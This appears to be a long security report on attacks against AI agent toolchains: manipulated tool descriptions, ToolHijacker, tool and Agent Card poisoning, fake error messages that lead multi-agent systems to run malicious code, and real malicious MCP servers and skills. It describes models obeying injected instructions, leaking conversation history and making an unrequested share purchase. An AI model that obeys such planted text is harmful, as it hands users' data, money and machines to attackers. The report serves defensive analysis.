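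Manipulation may work less well when most competing servers use it. In one test by Wang and colleagues, six of eight competing servers for telling the time had manipulative names or descriptions. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose an unaltered server every time, and the reason given in their output was that it was more straightforward. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulative ones. The test covered only one kind of server, so it is weak evidence.

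Sneh and colleagues automated the search for tool names and descriptions that models would choose more often. They took ten tasks with five real tools each, which gives each tool about a 20% chance of selection. In each of ten rounds, one model rewrote a tool's name and description, the researchers measured how often a victim model chose the tool in 100 requests, and the first model used that score to guide its next attempt. For comparison, they added a fixed set of promotional sentences, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, to the original descriptions. They also tested a defence in which the victim model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language before choosing. The table shows the percentage of requests in which each model chose the promoted tool.

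| Model | No attack | Automated search | Automated search, with defence | Fixed sentences | Fixed sentences, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 48.6 | 30.1 | 56.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.9 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 89.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 33.9 | 27.2 | 38.1 | 20.4 |
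| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 | 32.7 |

The fixed sentences did better than the automated search on five of the six models, so an attacker needs very little skill to get most of the benefit. But neutral rewriting removed much more of their effect than of the automated search's, perhaps because the search also changed the tool's name, which the defence left alone. Letting the attacking model practise against the defence raised its success on DeepSeek from 48.6% to 59.7%.

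The attacker in these tests could see the rival tools and a sample of users' requests. The automated search reached about 80% with this information and still reached about 60% without any of it. In a few runs, Gemini, acting as the attacking model, failed to raise its tool's score and copied its rivals' names instead. The interface did not allow duplicate names, so the copies had no effect.

### Getting onto the shortlist

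In all of these experiments, the model received the full list of available tools. A catalogue of thousands is too long to include in full, so some systems first use a retrieval program to shortlist tools whose descriptions resemble the request. In those systems, a malicious tool has to be shortlisted before it can influence the model.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack on agents that retrieve a shortlist of tools and then have a model choose from it. ToolHijacker writes a two-part description for the attacker's tool. One part resembles the requests that users are likely to make, which gets the tool onto the shortlist, and the other steers the model toward choosing it. The attacker cannot see the real catalogue, retrieval program or model, so ToolHijacker tests its drafts on substitutes.

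The researchers added a single malicious tool to a catalogue of 9,650 real ones. It was among the five tools shortlisted for 95.14% of requests, and GPT-4o chose it for 85.14%. In a smaller catalogue of 199 tools, GPT-4o chose it for 96.43%. The attack had a success rate of at least 70% on each of the eight models in the study. Without the attack, the same models nearly always chose a suitable tool.

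Both parts of the description mattered. In one set of tests on GPT-4o, the full description succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 5% without the part aimed at the model and 63% without the part aimed at the retrieval program.

ToolHijacker's advantage over older attacks depends on the size of the tool catalogue. On GPT-4o, the best older method succeeded only 37.29% of the time with the small catalogue but 80.00% with the large one, close to ToolHijacker's 85.14%. Existing defences did little in either case. One common type of filter looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, since machine-optimised text often reads strangely. Shi and colleagues tried two of these filters against the version of ToolHijacker that writes ordinary prose, and the better one missed 85.71% of the malicious descriptions.

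The models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Susceptibility varied so much between models that the old rates poorly predict how current models would behave.

### Is this just typosquatting?

Some of these problems already existed in package registries. A server on npm with a lookalike name deceives the person who installs it in much the same way as Tschacher's misspelt packages did in 2016. Cursor's mistake resembles dependency confusion, because two publishers used the same name and the software chose between them by a rule unrelated to their identity. That rule was the version number for Birsan's packages and the position in a list for Cursor.

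Selection by description differs from typosquatting because the model often has no name to get wrong. Someone who asks an agent for tomorrow's weather, for example, usually does not name a provider. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, both tools worked, and neither imitated a well-known name or contained a misspelling. A scan for lookalike names would not flag such tools, and neither would a check on the publisher's identity if the publisher gave its real one.

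Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a similar distinction in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems. They group tool squatting with identity and supply problems, for which they recommend measures such as signatures and mutual authentication. They put manipulated descriptions in a separate group, where the remedy is to check and clean the text that the model reads. They also put name clashes in this second group, a placement that suits accidental clashes better than deliberate impersonation.

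It is less clear when a persuasive description becomes an attack. Sneh and colleagues compare the practice to search engine optimisation. When developers use it to promote legitimate tools, the main victims are their rivals, who lose business to a tool that may be no better. Users lose out only if the winning tool is worse, costs more or does something harmful. But an attacker could use the same methods to attract requests to a malicious tool without impersonating anyone.

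A tool's description also has no effect until the tool is on the list the agent chooses from. Wang and colleagues assume that the user has already installed the malicious server, and Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker can get a tool into the catalogue. The experiments measure what happens after that, and provide little evidence of how often malicious tools get onto the list.

There is little evidence of real attacks from this period. Li and Gao found malicious instructions in the descriptions of 14 of the 44,499 Python tools they had collected by early July 2025, and most of the 14 looked like demonstrations. They deliberately searched only descriptions containing a marker that attackers often use to get a model's attention, so they would have missed any tool that just claimed to be the best.

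## What a false component can reach inside the chain

Once a chain has accepted a false component, the component can inherit the chain's trust in four ways: it can run with a program's rights on a computer, use the credentials the chain supplies, read the content of the tasks it receives, and influence the chain through the text it returns. A component can have one of these abilities without the others. In the invoice example, a fake payments agent runs on the attacker's machines and cannot open any files on the clerk's computer, while a fake email server that the host starts on that computer can open nearly all of them.

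| Channel | False component in the invoice job | What it sees | What it holds | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rights | Email server on the clerk's computer, or a script in the invoice skill | Every file the clerk can open | The clerk's rights on that computer | It copies, alters or deletes files and starts other programs |
| Credentials | Email server with the mailbox key, or payments agent with a forwarded banking token | Whatever the key or token opens | The key or token, until it expires or someone cancels it | It reads and sends the firm's mail or moves its money, even after the job ends |
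| Task content | Payments agent on the attacker's machines | Supplier, amount, account number and any history the orchestrator attaches | A copy of all this | It leaves the invoice unpaid, reports it as paid, or uses the details for a later fraud |
| Returned instructions | The payments agent's card or reply, the email tool's description, or the text of the skill | Nothing extra at first | No authority of its own | It gets the orchestrator to pay another account or send out data, if the model complies |

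### The rights of a running program

A local MCP server is an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* explains. A skill's script has the same permissions in products that run it without isolation, but it runs only when the agent decides to run it.

The security company OX Security found an extreme case in GPT Researcher, an agent for online research. Users could add a local MCP server by supplying the command that starts it. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the software ran any command it received, even one that did not start an MCP server, and returned an error only after the command had run. The researchers traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the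 settings.

As with other approval prompts, that is little help against impersonation, because the user may be mistaken about whose program it is.

Attacks through code are also more reliable than attacks through persuasion. Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* (2025) describes a study in which researchers built working examples of twelve kinds of attack by malicious MCP servers. Attacks through configuration settings, start-up code and tool behaviour succeeded every time, while misleading descriptions and fake prompts "often" fooled the models. The researchers also generated 120 malicious servers and tested two open-source scanners on them. One scanner identified four. The other caught most servers with obviously malicious code but missed deceptive text.

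### Keys and tokens

Many components need a credential to do their jobs, so an attacker who impersonates one may be given the credential without having to steal it. For example, a clerk might give a fake email server the credential for a mailbox because the real server would need it too.

*7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) cites a count by the security company Astrix of 5,200 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% required credentials, and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which keep working until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with defined permissions. Hosts passed 79% of the fixed keys to servers in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts.

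A local component can often reach other components' keys as well. Under the usual setup instructions, users store each server's keys unencrypted in the host's settings file. Every local server runs with the user's permissions, so it can read that file. The fake email server might therefore find the key to the firm's accounting system there, although nobody connected the two. A remote component cannot read this file and gets only the credentials the chain sends it.

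Sometimes the chain sends a false component the user's own access token. An orchestrator that has logged in to the bank on the clerk's behalf holds such a token, and the simplest way to let a payments agent work is to forward it. An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it. The bank can check that the token is genuine but may still not know whether the clerk, the orchestrator or the payments agent composed the request.

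Google gave a similar reason when it changed the rules for its Workspace office products in November 2026. It said its older programming interfaces dated from a time when "a valid OAuth token implied user intent". From February 2027, agents will have to connect through new interfaces that add checks on permissions and data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. The new MCP servers for Workspace also prompt a person to confirm sensitive actions.

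### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a legitimate program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from the programmer Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes events that took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and choose the file where it wrote debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded statistics about its use. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

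The customer had no right to touch that file but did not break into anything, and the compiler worked as its programmers intended. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

Tymshare first tried adding a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry permission to use it. A customer would have handed the compiler a capability for one output file. Since customers had no capability for the billing file, they could not have directed the compiler to it.

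A false payments agent that receives the clerk's token and empties the account is what Hardy would call a Trojan horse, not a confused deputy. He treats the two as companion problems. In a Trojan horse attack, a user lends authority to a program that turns out to be hostile. If a false component instead supplies an account number and the orchestrator uses its own bank access to pay into that account, the orchestrator is the confused deputy, and the false component never touches a credential.

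Forwarding a token can put a genuine component in the compiler's position. Suppose the orchestrator forwards a clerk's token to the firm's real accounting server, which also has its own access to every ledger. A false component earlier in the chain has added to the task a reference to the payroll file, which the server is allowed to open but the clerk is not. Unless the server's programmers tied each request to either the clerk's authority or the server's own, the server may fetch the file with its own access and put everyone's salary into a conversation that other components read.

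*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents on these grounds. The orchestrator would give the payments agent permission to pay one amount to one supplier instead of a token for the whole account. Narrower tokens work on a similar principle. This would limit what a false agent could take, but it would not completely solve the problem of the confused orchestrator. A language model that holds ten capabilities chooses among them partly based on text, some of which the attacker may have written, whereas Hardy's compiler chose between files using fixed code.

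### What a task gives away

Even a component without credentials needs some information to do its work. The payments agent needs the supplier's account number, and the email tool needs the message. A false component can keep copies of what it receives and request more.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with two agents connected through A2A. One was a financial assistant with access to a user's investment portfolio, and the other was the attacker's research assistant, which supplied market news. The user looked up the portfolio and then asked for a briefing on AI news, which the financial assistant delegated to the research assistant.

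Before delivering the briefing, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them, giving away the chat history, its standing instructions, and the list of its tools with their parameters. The financial assistant's log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final answer. The researchers could see these entries in a developer's display, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the briefing.

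A2A allows this kind of exchange because a legitimate remote agent may need to know which market or period the user has in mind. Unit 42 therefore reported no flaw in the protocol, and it had not seen the attack in real use.

The researchers argue that MCP servers are less suited to the technique because they usually handle each call separately and do not run on a language model. That describes most servers, but an attacker could put a model behind a fake "sales data" tool. A tool can also request extra information by defining a parameter for it, and Unit 42 itself lists tool parameters that collect the conversation history among the threats to MCP.

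### Instructions that come back

In Unit 42's second demonstration, which used the same two agents, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had never asked for. It described extra processing that the job supposedly required, and the financial assistant made the purchase with its own trading tool. The research assistant held no brokerage credentials and never contacted the broker. It did need to know which tools the financial assistant had, which an attacker could learn through the questioning used in the first demonstration.

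These two demonstrations show that the attack can work, but without repeated trials they don't measure how often it does.

A component can also deliver instructions through its description, before it does any work. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists the "rug pull" as one form, in which a harmless tool turns malicious after the user has approved it. A poisoned description may lead the model to misuse a different, genuine tool, as in Li and Gao's experiment with the email recipient.

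The largest test of poisoned descriptions among these studies is MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025. It tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases built around 45 real MCP servers, according to AI Central's *The Model Context Problem*. The attacks succeeded in more than 60% of cases on several models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the highest rate was 72.8%, on OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at following instructions from any source, though all of these models are now old.

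Agent Cards have the same weakness when an orchestrator copies them into its model's context. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a remote agent that hides instructions in its card, which the orchestrator's model may treat as part of its own instructions. The orchestrator can then send sensitive user data to an address the attacker controls, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning*, a reprint of the same research. A false agent can therefore do harm even if the orchestrator reads its card and chooses another agent.

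Among components that scanners have flagged, malicious text is more common than malicious code. *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22% contained injected instructions or poisoned descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation or loading. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% told agents to send data out. These are shares of what one vendor considered suspicious, so they are of little use for estimating how common malicious components are. They do suggest that preventing skills from running scripts would leave most of the problem in place.

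### Honest agents that pass on a lie

In the first large experiment to compare them, a chain of agents often resisted such instructions less well than a single agent, even though several models in the chain had a chance to object.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In a typical team, an orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web, read files, and write or run code. The attack came from a web page that the user asked the system to look at, not from a malicious agent.

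It proceeded roughly as follows:

1. The page leads the browsing agent to download a file.
2. When an agent tries to read the file, it finds text that imitates an error message, claiming that the system has to run the file in order to read it.
3. The agent reports the "error" to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator treats the report as a colleague's account of a technical problem and tells the code-running agent to run the file.

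The file contained a short, undisguised program that would give an outsider control of the computer. The researchers modified the code-running agent to record any attempt to run the program instead of running it. They tested three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows how often each system tried to run the program.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
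|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems. Simple averages of the rates in the table would be somewhat higher, from 49% to 77%.

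When a user openly asked for the same kind of malicious action, systems running GPT-4o never carried it out. Older styles of prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. The false error worked because the orchestrator treated its agents' reports as true and tried to fix the problem they reported. Triedman and colleagues call the agents confused deputies, which make an attacker's demand look like a trusted agent's output.

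Refusals and warnings from one agent also failed to stop harmful code from being run. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but then reported success. The orchestrator told it to run the program, and it did. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

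The success rate depended heavily on how the attack arrived. On AutoGen, it fell to around 20% when a single web page contained both the false error and the program. On MetaGPT, the web attack succeeded in 45% of runs, but a similar local file succeeded in only 3%.

The researchers did not test a false component. Such a component would be in a stronger position than their web page because it could send the orchestrator a false error report without first deceiving an honest agent.

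### Do models trust other agents more than users?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will do for another agent what it refuses to do for a person. The researchers gave models command-line access and tried to get them to install malware in three ways. In the first, the user asked for it. In the second, the researchers hid the request in a document that the model retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it.

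They tested 18 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each.
- **Anthropic:** Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus.
- **Google:** Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro.
- **Mistral:** Magistral Medium, Mistral Large, Mistral Small and Devstral.
- **Other open models:** Llama 3.3, Llama 4, two sizes of Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The paper's main result is that 94.4% of the 18 models were vulnerable to the user's request, 83.3% to the document and 100% to the other agent. A model counted as vulnerable if it installed the malware at least once across six versions of the request, each run up to three times. Only Llama 4 always refused the user, so the claim that models refuse people but obey agents is based on one model. Two more, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, resisted the document but not the other agent.

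The detailed results are better evidence. This table shows how many of the six versions worked on some of the more resistant models.

| Model | Request from the user | Hidden in a document | Request from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Across all 18 models, about 74% of the versions worked when they came from the user, 58% from a document, and just over 80% from another agent. For most models, the gap is smaller than the headline suggests.

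Trust in other agents also may not explain it. The wording changed along with the source of the command, although Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they changed nothing else. The user's request and the document surrounded the command with crude pressure, such as orders to ignore prior knowledge and not to ask for confirmation. The second agent received only the command, and it had standing instructions to expect other agents to call on it to carry out operations. A model might refuse the pushy version because it looks like an attack, yet accept the plain one as ordinary work. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would also have had to test the plain command in a user's request.

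A follow-up test supports the simpler explanation that agents do what their tools allow. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking network connections and retested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks through the user and the document still worked, because the models passed the hidden command along with the network address. The attack through another agent failed on all three, because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. When the researchers used a tool with options for running other programs, the attack through another agent succeeded again on all three.

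### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested much newer models, although neither repeated the comparison between users and agents.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, planted instructions in the documentation of a third-party code library and asked coding agents to check the library for security problems. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the same text could lead Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to run a malicious program. The agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands. The article gives no success rate, but the demonstration shows that these newer models were still vulnerable in the summer of 2026.

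*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey, August 2026) studied instructions that spread from agent to agent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* describes its two settings, a small team working on shared code and a chain of agents that met briefly and then lost their working memory. Some files survived between sessions. According to *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, 88% of the attempts to pass on an instruction went through one such file, which held the agent's description of itself. The next agent picked up the instruction in 55% of those cases, compared with about 17% for ordinary working files.

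The results depended on both the model and the setting. In the coding team, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted an ideological message about AI superiority, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 ignored it. In the chain, however, GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own file, deleted it and warned the other agent. IBTimes UK reports that frontier models tended to resist better, with exceptions, but Xakep reports almost no link between a model's abilities and its resistance.

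The researchers nearly stopped the spread by adding a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that warned about such messages. They then spent 15 rounds refining the messages against Haiku 4.5 and tried more than 150 versions, none of which infected more than one agent in the chain. This is encouraging for defending against instructions that must be copied from agent to agent. The same warning might work less well against a false payments agent, which needs to persuade the orchestrator only once.

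### The October 2026 cases

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published real-world cases. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, lists organisations that had acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities over the previous five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government.

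Mohiuddin's attacks started with a minor agent, such as one that translates text or analyses data, which often had weak filters or none. That agent passed the attacker's instruction on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carried it out because it came from inside the organisation. In some cases this led to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. Here too the server is a confused deputy, because it uses its own network access on the attacker's behalf.

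The two cases with published severity scores are Rapid7's, which scored 2.7 out of 10, and Google's, which scored 8. Rapid7 fixed its flaw in September. Google's flaw affected a toolkit that connects agents to databases. The toolkit would follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking where it led. Google fixed this by restricting the addresses that the toolkit would accept.

Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting". An attacker gets in through one protocol, such as MCP, and then uses the trust between systems to reach abilities available only through another, such as A2A. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers this a form of prompt injection rather than something new, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a report on the Russian site iXBT.

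Vervier seems right about how the attack begins, since an agent follows text that it should have treated as data. Mohiuddin's term describes what happens next, when each system checks requests from outside but accepts those from neighbouring systems. The difference matters for defence because a company that thinks only of prompt injection may concentrate on filtering text. Google's fix did not depend on recognising malicious text, since it would have blocked the forbidden address whoever asked for it.

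Neither report describes any of these organisations letting in an impostor. The cases are relevant because a false component would start as an internal agent whose requests the others accept, a position that Mohiuddin's attacks had to reach.

### What needs a second mistake

A false component only has to be admitted to the chain to use the rights of its process, keep the credentials and data that the chain sends it, and report false results. No model has to misbehave, and thefts since September 2025 have happened this way. But sharing a name with a real component is not the same as being admitted. In tests of client software in September 2026, a name clash alone did not transfer any agent-specific credential.

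A component generally needs help from a model or a host to reach anything beyond what it has received. Unit 42's research assistant could buy shares only because the financial assistant ran its own trading tool on request. A host that required the user's approval first could have stopped the purchase.

A faulty host can make the model's judgement irrelevant. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that two researchers presented flaws in three companies' agent software in August 2026. The software carried out tool requests without checking that a model had written them. In several cases the model never ran, so neither its training nor its instructions could block the requests.

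Exploiting Amazon's flaw required a logged-in user, and exploiting Google's required control over parts of the session's record or the ability to submit tool requests as a user. Vercel's required untrusted code already running in an isolated environment, which is roughly where a careful host would confine a false component. All three companies released fixes, but a similar shortcut remained in an open-source Amazon library in early August.

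More of this checking now falls to the people who write hosts and servers. According to *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri), the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 closed one route for returned instructions by stopping servers from sending the host unsolicited prompts, but it left developers to build many of the security boundaries themselves. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, also sees enforcement moving from the protocol to developers and the machines that run their software. Developers can still limit the damage from a missed check by giving each agent fewer powers. The flaws in the Amazon, Google and Vercel software were of no use to an attacker when the agent had no sensitive tools.

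## False tools and skills found in use, September 2025 to December 2026

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was an email tool, much like the one in the invoice example. The security company Koi reported it on 25 September 2025, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). Over the next fourteen months, researchers found hundreds of false tools and skills. Most of their figures are for packages, listings or downloads, and hardly any are for victims.

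### An email tool under an unclaimed name

Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as password resets. Postmark kept its MCP server on GitHub and later confirmed that it had not published the server on npm. An outside developer copied the code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp", the same name Postmark used. Users therefore had no misspelling to notice and no genuine npm package to compare it with.

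The copy worked properly for 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The model supplied only the recipient, subject and text, and the tool added the outside address afterwards, so the change was not visible to the model. Koi discovered the theft when its monitoring software flagged the new version's behaviour.

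Koi describes the developer as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects. Users therefore needed to know whether he worked for Postmark, because confirming that he was a real person would not have helped.

Developers chose to install this component and recommended it to colleagues, and their AI assistants then used it whenever they sent an email.

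The number of people it affected is much harder to establish. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week but gave no total, and did not separate the malicious version from the clean ones. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) quotes a Koi researcher who called these "1,500 weekly compromised installations", but the figure is for downloads. One company's build system may download the same package many times, and some of the downloads may be of earlier, clean versions.

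Users who had installed a clean version could have received the malicious one without deciding to download it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that a host set to use the "latest" version of an MCP server fetches it again on each load.

Koi also estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called the result a guess, and only the download figure was measured, so the range is not a count of stolen emails.

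The developer deleted the package from npm without answering Koi's questions. This stopped new downloads but did not remove copies already installed.

### Hundreds of fake skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users can install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

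The Hacker News reported that Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and judged 341 of them malicious. Koi attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Some of the skills had names that misspelt ClawHub, such as "clawwhub". Others claimed to manage cryptocurrency wallets, summarise YouTube videos, connect to Google's office products or keep the assistant up to date. Many of these imitated a type of tool more than any particular product.

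The main campaign relied on persuading people to install malware. Each skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. The instructions led Mac users to Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, and Windows users to a program that recorded keystrokes. The attackers wanted cryptocurrency keys, saved passwords and the credentials that programmers use to reach other computers.

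A person therefore chose both to install the skill and to run the supposed prerequisite. A few other skills in Koi's audit required less action from the user, because they hid a backdoor inside working code or sent out the assistant's stored credentials.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) separately lists 386 skills from the campaign, 354 of them from one account with almost 7,000 downloads. That account published 28 copies of an "auto-updater" skill, each with a different string of characters at the end of its name. The 386 are therefore listings, not distinct tools or attackers, and they appear to include a few skills that OpenSourceMalware itself marks as not malicious.

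OpenSourceMalware gives partial download totals for groups of near-identical skills. Dividing each total by the number of copies gives a rough idea of which disguises worked best:

| Subject of the fake skill | Copies found | Downloads | Downloads per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub itself | 30+ | 3,000+ | about 100 |
| Yahoo Finance | 26+ | 1,000+ | about 38 |
| Automatic updates | 31+ | 500+ | about 16 |
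| Trends on X | 27+ | 400+ | about 15 |
| Finding insiders' wallets | 26+ | 300+ | about 12 |
| Polymarket, a betting site | 43+ | 500+ | about 12 |
| YouTube | 60+ | 400+ | about 7 |

Skills using the marketplace's own name were downloaded far more often than the rest. New users may have searched for an official ClawHub tool and taken whatever they found. The totals are minimums, and some downloads may have come from researchers or automated programs.

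Estimates of how much of ClawHub was malicious range from about 8% to about 17%. Bitdefender, another security company, put the share at about 17% in the first weeks, according to Unit 42. Koi's first audit put it at 12%. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but the marketplace had grown faster, to over 10,700 skills, so the share fell to about 8%.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 skills. Its researchers scanned a saved copy of the marketplace and checked the flagged skills by hand, counting all versions of a skill as one. That rule would not have merged the 28 auto-updaters, because each had its own name. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter standard of proof or a copy saved at a different time.

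OpenSourceMalware's team came across the first of these skills within minutes, and many had the malicious instructions in plain text in their opening paragraph. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills and automatically hiding any with more than three reports. That might remove an obvious fake, but users would have had little reason to report postmark-mcp, because it did what they had installed it to do.

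### A worm that planted an MCP server

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a worm (self-spreading malware) called SANDWORM_MODE. It began in npm packages with misspelt names. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) counts 19 malicious packages under two publisher names. They imitated popular programming tools, including the coding agent Claude Code, OpenClaw and the small library supports-color, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026).

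The malware stole cryptocurrency keys as soon as it ran. Socket told SecurityWeek that it left more conspicuous steps for later, which helped it get past security tests that run a package only briefly. In the second stage, it collected secrets from password managers, infected existing code and planted an MCP server in the victim's AI tools. It also contained code to disguise itself using a language model on the victim's computer, and an inactive function for wiping the victim's files.

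This case is unusual because nobody chose the planted MCP server, although a programmer, or a coding agent working for one, may have chosen the misspelt package by mistake. Malware that can edit a host's settings can add a false component without deceiving the user or the model. A host that trusts its settings file has no basis for flagging the new entry as suspicious.

npm later removed all the packages. Their number says little about how many computers they reached, since a worm can spread well beyond the packages that first carried it.

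### Fake projects that AI assistants recommended

Attackers also used GitHub to distribute false components. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that attackers had cloned a genuine MCP server that connects AI assistants to health data from Oura's fitness rings. They created fake contributors and fake copies of the project to make it look established, and the clone appeared on a registry called MCP Market. The clone installed SmartLoader, a program that downloads other malware, which then installed a password stealer called StealC.

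In July, Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) connected SmartLoader to a much larger operation called FakeGit. Island, which makes a web browser for businesses, found about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April.

Some attackers impersonated publishers as well as projects. One account copied an established developer's profile under a username that differed by a single character. An edit-distance check on project names would have missed this because the misspelling was in the owner's username.

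Many of the projects had nothing to do with the tools they advertised. Island examined one that claimed to connect AI assistants to Databricks, a data analysis service. The download contained a launcher, a program for running code, and malware disguised as a text file, but no MCP server. Running it would have started the malware without giving the user a working connector.

Island also tested whether AI assistants would find these projects without being given a link. Its researchers asked Claude Code for a free skill that writes prompts for making videos, and for instructions to install it. Claude searched the web and opened one genuine project and one malicious one. In the run Island describes in detail, Claude recommended the genuine project but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps, including how to click past a security warning. In other runs,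 Claude noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the malicious project.

The researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart. Gemini listed a malicious project first. ChatGPT included the same project in a list of three and called it the best place to start.

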